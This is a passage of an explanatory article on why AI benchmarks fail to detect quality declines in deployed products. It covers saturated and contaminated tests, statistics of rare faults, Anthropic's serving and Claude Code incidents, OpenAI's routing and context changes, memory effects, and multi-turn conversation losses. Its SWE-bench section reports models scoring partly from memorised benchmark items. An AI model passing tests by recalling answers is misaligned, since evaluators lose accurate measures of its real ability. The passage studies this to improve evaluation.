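| Applying knowledge and writing a text | 8.4% | 1.8% | 0.22 |
| Reading text in an image and writing a new text | 2.1% | 0.9% | 0.43 |
| Recognising what an image shows and writing code | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0.09 |

Applying knowledge and writing a text was the most common combination in the conversations. If success on it fell by 20 points, users' overall success rate would fall by about 1.7 points, but the benchmark average would fall by only 0.4. Ye and colleagues found that the few benchmark tasks with this combination require a short explanation or answer, whereas users wanted a finished report or policy, so the benchmark average might fall by even less.

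The Copilot conversations date from August and September 2024, and the catalogue runs to May 2026, so the ratios compare older use with newer tests. The ratios also count every task in the catalogue equally, although companies report scores on only a few of these benchmarks. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a narrower field, where benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while users want knowledge they can apply and structured explanations.

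### Items that no longer register a change

A test with the right mix of requests can still miss a decline if its items are too easy. A model that has become worse at long calculations, for example, will still multiply seven by eight correctly. When current models get nearly every item right, the benchmark is saturated, and it takes a large loss of ability to lower the score. Items that every version gets wrong can't show a decline either, because accuracy on them is already zero.

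Several well-known tests have few items on which models get mixed results. Xu and Wu tried 30 items from each test and counted an item as mixed if at least one model got it right between 10% and 90% of the time in ten attempts. MMLU-Pro had only two mixed items. GPQA Diamond, a selection from GPQA, had eight, as did IFEval, an older test of following instructions. IFEval's successor, IFEval++, had three, while Omni-MATH hard had 21.

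These samples are small, so two items out of 30 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 2% to 21%. The rule also leaves out items that one version always gets right and the next always gets wrong, though these would be very informative. Still, if only 7% of a benchmark's items can change in result, and the success rate on those items falls by 20 percentage points, the overall score falls by 1.4 points.

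Contamination makes this worse. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers were in the data that a model learned from, so that the model can partly answer from memory. If it can do this for a share *c* of the items, a fall of *d* points on unfamiliar problems lowers the score by only

$$(1-c)\,d$$

If a model has memorised a third of the test items, a nine-point decline looks like six points. The decline can disappear altogether if the new version was also trained on more of the items than the old one.

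SWE-bench Verified, for a while the standard test of programming ability, had both problems. It has 500 items, each a bug or missing feature that someone reported in one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets the report and the code, and its solution must pass tests that it can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting the score. The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

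Engineers audited 138 items in a coding benchmark that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that the task description didn't mention. The roughly 82 flawed items made up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge could score roughly 84% at most, and the best score was already within three points of that.

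Some models did have inside knowledge of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description leaves out, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that this setting had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. When OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the items, all three reproduced original fixes or other exact details for some of them. This proves that the models had seen part of the benchmark, but not how much.

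OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public items rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that after a second audit the company estimated that about 30% of the items were broken. If that estimate is right, the best model passed at least a third of the broken items, because only 70% of all the items are sound. Some broken items have tests so lenient that an incomplete solution passes. Human reviewers judged this to be the main problem with 9.4% of the benchmark, and the automated review put the figure at 4.1%. These items can hide a decline because a model that starts leaving its work unfinished will still pass them.

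### A rare fault in a large average

Suppose a test has none of these defects and its items are a random sample of real requests. Suppose also that a fault affects 0.8% of requests, a share taken from a real fault in Anthropic's service, and cuts the success rate on them from 90% to 45%, while the rate on all other requests stays at 90%. The average then falls by 0.008 × 45, or 0.36 percentage points. For a product that handles a million requests a day, that means 3,600 more failures daily.

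A 1,000-item test would contain about eight of the affected requests. A 100-item test would have a 45% chance of containing none. Even the larger test would be unlikely to reveal the fault, because its score depends on which items happened to be in the sample. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a success rate *p* and *n* items, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{1000}}\approx 0.0095$$

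or about 0.95 points, well over twice the fall that the tester is looking for.

The chance that a test detects a real change of a given size is its statistical power. Suppose each version gets its own sample of items, and the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. To detect a fall of δ with 80% power, each version needs about

$$n\approx\frac{2p(1-p)(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times 0.9\times 0.1\times 7.85}{0.0036^2}\approx 109{,}000$$

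items. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 1,000 items per version, the power is about 6%, so the test would raise an alarm scarcely more often than if there were no fault at all.

Testing both versions on the same items reduces the number of items needed, because a hard item then counts against both. In the best case, where every unaffected item gives the same result both times, about 2,200 items would be enough. Real models' replies vary, so the number needed is somewhere between 2,200 and 109,000. Collecting several replies per item reduces the effect of this variation but doesn't add affected requests, so a test with fifty replies to each of 1,000 items still includes only about eight affected requests.

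Someone who tests the affected kind of request separately has to detect a fall of 45 points instead of 0.36, and 20 such requests per version give slightly more than 80% power. A random sample of 2,500 requests would contain about 20 of them.

It is hard to know which requests to separate. A company could divide its traffic into 100 kinds and test each one, but with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, it would get about five per update. If it made the threshold a hundred times stricter to prevent this, it would need about 40 requests of each kind, or 4,000 per version, which is still a small fraction of 109,000. It would have to collect extra examples of the rare kinds, and to estimate overall success it would have to weight the results by $u_k$ again.

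The kinds must also separate the requests the fault affects from those it doesn't. If the fault affects only very long requests and the company has divided its traffic by topic, the long requests may be spread evenly over all 100 topics. Each topic's success rate then falls by the same 0.36 points as the average, so dividing the test by topic doesn't make the fault easier to detect. Length, language and type of attached file are therefore worth recording as well as topic.

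### When benchmarks and people agree

Despite these blind spots, benchmark scores often agree with people's preferences about which models are better. Miller and Tang compared the companies' best models as of May 2025 on four tests. Gemini 2.5 came first on an automated test of whether replies stay faithful to a source document, and in two contests, in web development and creative writing, where people vote for the better of two replies. Claude came second on the automated test and in the web development contest.

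The results of Hong and colleagues suggest that users also benefit from long-term progress. They had 26 models answer 4,900 requests from users of a Chinese assistant who had been unhappy with the original reply. A model trained on users' feedback then estimated whether each new reply would satisfy the user. Later versions mostly did better. The estimated share of satisfying replies rose from 35.9% for DeepSeek V3 to 49.7% for V4 Pro, and from 50.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 57.1% for 3.1 Pro.

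It would be a mistake to expect the same agreement about small changes between neighbouring versions. Suppose a benchmark score equals a model's true standing with users plus an unrelated error, and that the errors have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3 points. Among a varied group of models whose true standings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between score and standing is

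$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2+3^2}}\approx 0.96$$

which is close to perfect. Among successive versions of one model, whose standings have a standard deviation of only 1 point, it is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+3^2}}\approx 0.32$$

The benchmark and its errors are the same in both cases, but the differences between the models have become smaller than the errors.

OpenAI's models may be an example. In the study by Hong and colleagues, the share of good replies fell from 37.1% for GPT-5.1 to 30.8% for GPT-5.2, then rose to 41.2% for GPT-5.5. With 4,900 items, a fall of 6.3 points is too large to be sampling error. Yet GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-5.1, 75.0% to 72.5%, on another test in the same study, which measured how well a model can predict users' feedback. The fall may not mean that users in general were less satisfied, because the requests came from one Chinese assistant and the model that graded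 the replies predicts real feedback correctly only 77.2% of the time.

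## Faults in the product around the model

When someone types a request into ChatGPT or Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, several layers of software process it before and after the model does. A fault in one of these layers can make the replies worse even when the model is the same one the company tested.

| Layer | What it does | In a test through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Serving hardware and software | Computes the reply, on several makes of chip | Runs, but perhaps on different machines from the user's |
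| Routing | Sends each request to a server | Runs, for API traffic only |
| Sampling | Picks each token from the model's probabilities | Runs, often with the tester's own settings |
| System prompt | Gives the model the company's standing instructions | Absent, unless the tester writes one |
| Default settings | Apply to users who choose nothing | The tester chooses |
| Memory | Adds details from a user's earlier conversations | Absent |
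| Context handling | Cuts or summarises a long conversation | Absent from single-reply tests, otherwise usually the tester's own |

Evaluators have good reasons to leave these layers out of their tests. Each company's layers are different and can change without notice, which makes it hard to compare models or repeat a test. The layers may also make the product behave better than the model alone. OpenAI says its safety test results for GPT-5.5 describe only the model, and it expects fewer violations in production because other safeguards operate there.

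The missing layers made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Its organisers run every model through the same simple harness, the program that connects a model to its tools or, here, to a game. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it scored 38.3% with OpenAI's own harness and wrote a sixth as many tokens. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and used compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. ChatGPT and Codex do both. A threefold difference from the harness alone is hard to dismiss, although OpenAI had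 an obvious interest in a higher score and gives only the combined effect of the two settings.

In that case the test understated what users of the product would get. A test can also overstate what they get, especially if the product has changed since. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes a service that engineers constantly adjust to save money. It routes requests by location, free capacity, chip type and conversation length. GPT-5.6 Sol itself rewrote some of the code that runs on the chips, which helped cut serving costs by 20%. OpenAI checks such code for correctness, and none of these changes is supposed to make replies worse. But a test run before a change can't detect a fault the change introduced.

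### Three faults in Claude's servers

Three faults of this kind overlapped at Anthropic in August and September 2025. The company runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and sells access through its own API and two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

The first fault was in the routing. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take into account up to a million tokens of text at once, a limit called the context window. From August 5, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers by mistake. On August 29, a routine change to how the service spread its load unintentionally sent many more short requests there. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%.

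About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. This is far higher than the share of requests that were misrouted, because each user sends many requests. It includes people who got one slightly worse reply and never noticed. Others were affected much more because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too.

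Suppose 100 users send 20 requests each, and 0.8% of the 2,000 requests, or 16, go to a wrong server. If the routing handled each request independently, about 15 users would have a request misrouted, nearly all of them only one. If it were completely sticky, all 16 could come from a single user. The average quality would be the same, but that user would have good reason to complain that Claude had become much worse, while the other 99 would have had no requests misrouted.

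Misrouting also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI, so someone who tested Claude through Vertex AI would almost certainly have found nothing wrong. Anthropic does not report how much worse the misrouted replies were, so it is impossible to calculate how many tasks failed because of them.

The second fault began on August 25 with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's chips. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the reply. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic undid the change.

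The third fault was in sampling. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then removes the least likely tokens and draws one of the rest at random. Finding the most likely tokens requires sorting, which is slow when a model is spread over many chips. On Google's chips, Anthropic used a faster, approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the unlikely tokens.

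In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token was sometimes left out when the next token was sampled, and they added a workaround. The token was left out because some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025, the engineers corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround. They did not know that the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the approximate sorting, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

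Suppose a model is writing the bookkeeper's formula and assigns a probability of 0.90 to TRIM, the correct next function, 0.06 to CLEAN and 0.03 to VALUE, with 0.01 left for everything else. If TRIM drops out of the candidates, the software rescales the rest, raising CLEAN to 0.6 and VALUE to 0.3. The software can then no longer choose TRIM, even though the model computed the same probabilities as before.

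This fault appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together). It also depended on which operations had run just before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and found complaints about Opus 3 consistent with it. The company could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

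### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then released them to a small group of users before a wider release. Complaints began in early August but at first looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company did not open an investigation until late in the month. It blames its reliance on noisy evaluations, and a fault in 0.8% of requests is far too small for an ordinary test to detect. It also did not run its quality evaluations continuously on the production system, where the routing fault was.

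Anthropic gives a more surprising reason as well: Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that writes a syntax error may run the code, see the error message and correct the line before the evaluator marks the result. If a fault causes a mistake on a share *f* of the items, and the model corrects a share *r* of those mistakes in time, the score falls by at most

$$f(1-r)$$

If the model makes mistakes on 10% of the items and recovers from 90% of them, its score falls by one percentage point. A person watching the same work would see something go wrong in one task out of ten and would have to wait for the model to fix it. A stray Thai word may not lower the score, since the rest of the answer can still be correct, but it gives the reader a reason to doubt the rest. Anthropic does not publish a recovery rate, so it is unknown how much of the damage was hidden by recovery.

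Engineers had difficulty diagnosing the faults from users' complaints. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine.

Some users suspect companies of quietly weakening their models when demand is high. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but outsiders can't check this. The dates, percentages and code in its account are good evidence that the three faults were real, but they can't rule out other faults the company has not found.

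### A lower default for reasoning effort

In March and April 2026, users again complained about Claude, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. None of the changes affected the API. A benchmark run through the API in those weeks would therefore have correctly shown that the model hadn't changed, but it wouldn't have detected that these products had got worse.

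The first change was to reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it replies. More thinking generally gives better results, but it also takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. Anthropic had set Claude Code's default to high in February. Opus 4.6 then sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium on March 4.

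Evaluations had shown that medium effort slightly lowered Claude Code's intelligence but made waits much shorter on most tasks. Anthropic judged this trade-off worthwhile, made medium the default, and announced the change in a message inside the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The company made the setting more visible so that they could raise it, but most stayed on medium. On April 7, it restored the high default and called the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff".

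The evidence for that verdict is users' feedback, which is less one-sided than it sounds. Users had also complained about the long waits, and those who stayed on medium may have been content with it or never thought about the setting. A small average loss can still outweigh the benefit of shorter waits if most of it falls on difficult tasks, where a wrong turn wastes an hour of a programmer's time. Anthropic has not published results that would show whether most of the loss fell on those tasks.

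Each benchmark score is measured at one effort setting, but users may be using another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists six effort levels for the model, from none to max, and gives medium as the API default. When OpenAI announced that the model had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on an index of programming tests, it was reporting the result at max. Someone who read the announcement and used the default would have gotten less reasoning from a model with the same name. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, counts three GPT-5.6 models and six effort levels in OpenAI's apps, which makes 18 combinations even without the choice between standard and fast speed. For this model family, OpenAI published a curve of results across effort levels instead of a single score. Readers can use the curve to see how much worse the results are at a lower setting, if the product shows which setting it is using.

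### Reasoning deleted after an idle hour

The second change was meant to save money and time. The service caches its earlier computation so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again each time the user continues it. It clears the cache after a period of inactivity, so a user who comes back later has to wait while it processes everything from the start. From March 26, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to shorten that text by deleting Claude's older reasoning once, then keep new reasoning as usual.

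The product was meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, but a programming error repeated the deletion on every later turn. Suppose a programmer returns from lunch and asks Claude Code to continue repairing a payment system. The model considers a solution and rejects it because it would charge some customers twice. Later, the record still contains its edits and messages but not its reasons for rejecting that solution, so the model may propose it again. If the programmer sent a message while the model was using a tool, the error also deleted the reasoning from the current piece of work. Users reported that the model forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

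Users also reported that their allowances were running out faster, which Anthropic believes was caused by the same error. A cache can reuse earlier computation only if the beginning of the text is unchanged, which is why Codex, for example, adds new messages at the end without changing earlier ones. Each deletion in Claude Code changed the earlier text, so the service had to compute much of it again.

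The error got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and few tests leave a session idle that long. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking, and incidentally suppressed the error in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, and Anthropic fixed it on April 10. The company later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the error when it had all the relevant files, and Opus 4.6 did not.

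Anthropic does not say how much the missing reasoning lowered Claude's success rate. The ARC-AGI-3 result is the closest thing to an estimate, because the official harness also discarded reasoning as the model worked. The comparison is loose because Claude Code kept the latest block of reasoning, programming is unlike puzzle games, and OpenAI changed how old moves were handled at the same time. Still, one model's score tripled between the two harnesses, which makes the users' complaints easy to believe.

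### A length limit that passed weeks of tests

The third change was a short instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls, which are actions such as opening a file or running a test. The instruction also limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks, saw no drop in the evaluations it used, and released it with the new model on April 16.

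While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. One bad result among many tests can be chance, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of tests or their margin of error. Chance is less likely, though, because both models showed the same drop. A real effect is also plausible because Anthropic says Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems.

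Anthropic chose to shorten the replies without knowing that this would make the code worse, because its earlier evaluations had not covered the affected work. With medium effort, by contrast, it had knowingly accepted slightly weaker results. The timing also made the harm harder to see. People who tried Opus 4.7 in its first four days had never used it without the length limit, so they could easily have blamed the new model for a fault in its instructions.

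The three changes affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general, erratic decline. When Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, only the effort setting had changed.

### GPT-5.6 Sol in July and August 2026

OpenAI's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol began with complaints that the model used up subscribers' allowances too fast. On July 12, 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux announced changes that would make it "more efficient across the board", though the exact effect was still to be measured (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). According to Latent Space's summary of a further post by Sottiaux, technical improvements gave users about 10% more use for the same allowance. OpenAI also reversed some experimental changes to reasoning effort and fixed a fault that made the model start too many subagents (helpers that take on parts of a task) at the higher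 effort settings. It cut the context limit from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 because the larger limit had had side effects on usage and billing.

*Is GPT-5.6's Context 1.05M, 500K, or 400K?* (2026) explains why users saw so many different numbers. The API limit stayed at 1,050,000 tokens in total. Codex allows much less, and the 272,000 tokens are its budget for input alone. One developer found that only 95% of this, or 258,400 tokens, was available in practice. The same margin on the old budget would have left 353,400, so a long session lost 95,000 tokens of working space. Keeping an older version of the program did not protect users, because OpenAI's servers can override the limit stored on their computers, and at least one such user received the lower limit.

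With a smaller budget, Codex compacts a long conversation into a summary sooner, and the summary can leave out a requirement that the user stated an hour earlier. This does not necessarily make the work worse. OpenAI reports that a fuller context window can slightly impair a model, and its much better ARC-AGI-3 score came from a harness that compacted at 175,000 tokens. A fair test would give Codex the same long tasks with both budgets. Without that test, the July episode is good evidence that the product changed while the model name stayed the same, but weak evidence that users' results got worse.

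In August, some ChatGPT subscribers discovered that they were not getting GPT-5.6. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one of them published the record of an August 23 request for GPT-5.6 with extended thinking. The server answered with GPT-5.5-mini, a smaller model, without notice. A user in another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), reported that such replies were still labeled GPT-5.6 Sol.

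OpenAI replied in that thread that it had worked on the problem. It said it may temporarily limit access to some models because of activity on an account, even a paid one, and that it could not give details of these checks. At least one affected user had received a warning that someone else might be using the account. The reply doesn't make clear how much of the rerouting was a fault and how much was an intended restriction applied to the wrong people, and forum posts can't show how common it was. But no benchmark would have detected the rerouting, because evaluators' API calls to GPT-5.6 don't go through ChatGPT's account checks.

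The harness, the context limit and the effort setting can each change a benchmark score while the model stays the same, as results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A different score in Codex than in the API therefore doesn't prove that Codex is swapping models too, although one participant argued that it did. The server's record of August 23 is much stronger evidence because it shows which model answered.

### Tests without memory and users with it

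In all these episodes, a company changed or broke something, but memory can make a user's replies differ from a tester's even when everything works as intended. For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. Each participant logged in to their own account, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the replies into a survey. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API, where the models had no record of any earlier conversation.

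Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations. When asked for companies, the stateless models recommended Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, while logged-in users got them 35% and 37% of the time. The replies to logged-in users varied more on all three measures for all nine prompts. People with different tastes ought to get different suggestions, so this variation isn't a defect in itself.

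The other four prompts were benchmark questions, two medical ones from MMLU and two moral judgements from ETHICS. Logged-in users collectively received all four possible answers to one of the medical questions, and such variety is harder to defend when only one answer is right. The researchers deliberately chose questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so the result is weak evidence of how often memory changes answers in general.

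To cover more questions, Wang and colleagues simulated users by placing either a stranger's past conversations or a short personal profile before each of 514 MMLU questions. They compared ten such users with ten stateless runs. Scores varied more between the simulated users than between the stateless runs, and Gemini's were also consistently lower than in any stateless run. The spread was comparable to the 3.7 points that separated the first and fifth models on a public ranking. When given past conversations, GPT-4o mini produced at least one answer absent from its ten stateless replies on 23% of the questions, and Gemini did so on 25%. Some of those new answers would also have appeared in another ten stateless replies.

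The lower Gemini scores are consistent with Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's finding that irrelevant text before a question can change the chance of a correct reply. The results from real accounts are harder to attribute to memory, because the chat products also had their own system prompts and settings. A user's stored history grows over months, so the text in front of a request can change while the model and its benchmark score stay the same. Each participant took part only once, so the results don't show whether replies get better or worse as that history grows.

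## Errors that appear only over a long conversation

A test item normally gives the model the whole request at once. In a conversation, the request often arrives in pieces, and the model replies before it has them all, filling the gaps with guesses. Chat products normally send the earlier messages and replies back to the model at every turn, so those guesses become part of the input for its next reply.

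*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem in which Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt per hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, the model may already have answered "three hours". That calculation remains in the transcript, and the model may adjust it instead of starting again.

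### Splitting complete requests into pieces

Laban and colleagues took 600 complete requests from existing benchmarks. The requests asked for Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, arithmetic, captions for tables, and summaries of documents. They split each request into a general aim and separate requirements. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The model being tested could make several attempts, because the conversation ended only when it answered correctly or the user had nothing left to reveal.

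"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Each model received each request ten times in its original form, ten times as a list of its pieces in one message, and ten times with those pieces spread over a conversation. On average, the models kept 95% of their original score with the list, so the rewording did little harm, but only 61% in conversation. GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6% to 72.6% on Python functions and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into just two pieces was enough to lower scores.

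Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. If $S_{90}$ and $S_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles of a model's ten scores on one request, then

$$\text{aptitude}=S_{90}\qquad\qquad \text{unreliability}=S_{90}-S_{10}$$

Aptitude, a model's near-best result, fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. Much of the rise in unreliability is a fall in the probability of success from nearly 1 to somewhere in the middle, so the results don't simply show equally able models having worse luck. Four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers. On those, a model that succeeds in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. A model that succeeds in six of the ten also has an aptitude of 100, but its unreliability is 100. A user has the conversation only once, so when it fails, they don't find out that another run would have worked.

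Switching off the randomness in GPT-4o's replies cut its unreliability on complete requests from 17.8 to 2.8 points but left it at about 30 points in conversations, probably because a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

In the transcripts, the models proposed full solutions too early and then built on their own wrong attempts. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and wrote long replies that introduced further assumptions. As a possible remedy, the researchers added a final message restating every requirement, which raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%. GPT-4o scored 90.9% when given the same list without any earlier conversation, so the conversation must account for the remaining 14 points.

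### The dispute over the cause

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it. They consider guessing a rational result of training that rewards helpful answers and often penalises evasive ones. They think the simulated users make the problem worse, because when the model guesses wrong, the user supplies the next requirement instead of objecting, and the model treats this as approval. They also argue that bigger models and better training can't solve the problem alone, because a vague message lacks the information needed to distinguish one user's meaning from another's.

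Their remedy is a mediator, a second language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the main model answers. It follows rules drawn from a few failed conversations, each paired with the complete request that had worked. These are the average scores on four tasks:

| Model | Complete request | Request in pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
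| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

The mediator helps a lot, but this is weak evidence about the cause. Its rewritten request makes the user's meaning explicit and also leaves the main model's earlier mistakes out of its input, and either could explain the gain. The experiment also had no simulated user who objects to wrong guesses, which a direct test of the claim about passive users would need. The argument about missing information fits this benchmark poorly too, because the user has stated every requirement by the last turn.

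*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) comes closer to separating the two explanations. On 48 of the arithmetic problems, each model received either the full transcript or only the user's messages, so the user was equally vague and passive in both cases. Without its own earlier replies, GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of the problems instead of 69%, and Mistral-7B solved 35% instead of 6%. Llama-4 Scout improved from 85% to 96%, which could be chance. The models' earlier replies therefore cause some of the errors. Liu and colleagues may still be right that an active user would prevent these errors, since rejecting a wrong guess can lead the model to drop it.

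Deleting the model's earlier replies does not always help, though. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last answer again. On tasks with right and wrong answers, this corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It improved calls to software tools but made code worse, perhaps because the final answer needed work contained in the earlier replies. The fault in Claude Code that deleted the model's earlier reasoning also removed useful work.

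Some of those rescues would have happened on any second attempt. To check, Li and colleagues compared edited and unedited transcripts of 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, a small open model. The edited versions scored 36 points higher, so a second attempt alone can't explain the gain in those conversations.

The same kind of error occurs in real chats. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat in which a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. It wrote correct code when the researchers removed its earlier reply. But 36.4% of the later messages in their chat logs made sense on their own, and one-sentence summaries of the model's earlier replies often worked as well as the full text. A test in which every message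 adds a requirement to the same task is therefore harder than much ordinary use, though it is easier in one way because the simulated users never change their minds.

Training may be able to close the gap in accuracy between requests given all at once and requests given in pieces. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports training Llama-3.1-8B to wait for the full request before answering, and then to answer as if the request had arrived all at once. Its accuracy on requests given in pieces rose from 44.7% to 71.7%.

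### Newer models lose less, but not equally

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the original test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Using the same six kinds of task, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the older GPT-4o lost 19.3. Grok lost more than Luna even though it scored highest on complete requests.

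The size of the loss depends heavily on how researchers run the test. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original study, while GPT-5.2 lost 43 in the study by Liu and colleagues, which left out the captions and summaries. It is therefore safer to compare models within one study than across several.

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) examined systems that search a collection of documents before answering. They ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models and 750 questions that each required facts from several documents. Scores fell by 11.7% on average when every search used all the user's messages so far. Unreliability rose by 47%, while the near-best score fell by only 1.9 points.

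Part of that loss came from rewording the question into pieces, which made some search methods miss the right documents even when all the pieces arrived together. With a simple keyword search, the rewording caused a loss of 11.7 points. Spreading the pieces over several turns recovered 5.2 of those points because the system searched again at each turn. When Handa and Azad compared only cases in which the system had found all the supporting documents both in conversation and in a single turn, answers in conversation still scored 11.6 points lower.

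GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points in conversation, while Gemma 4 31B lost 0.7. Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.1 points higher than Gemma on complete questions but about the same in conversation. A company that replaced Gemma with Llama could report a five-point improvement that users would not get if they asked their questions in pieces.

That swap is hypothetical, and these studies measure a gap between single-reply scores and performance in conversation, rather than a decline over time. They do show that the two can change independently, which must be possible for a decline in conversation to go unnoticed.

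A conversation can also overturn answers without splitting the request. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept benchmark questions whole and added a short exchange before or after them. In some exchanges, the user stated a false fact, proposed a wrong answer or asked "Are you sure?" In others, the user added background that the question didn't need. The researchers tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Mistral families. On a set of health questions, unneeded background did the most damage, turning up to 27.2% of good answers bad.

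Other answers improved, which can hide the losses in the total score. The reported rates also include answers that changed by chance, so they probably overstate the effect of the added exchange.

### A hundred turns without an alarm

If single-reply tests miss these errors, a company might hope to notice them by monitoring conversations. It usually doesn't know the right answers to users' questions, so it would have to look for other signs of errors, such as replies that contradict each other. Şenol tested whether such signs appear in time.

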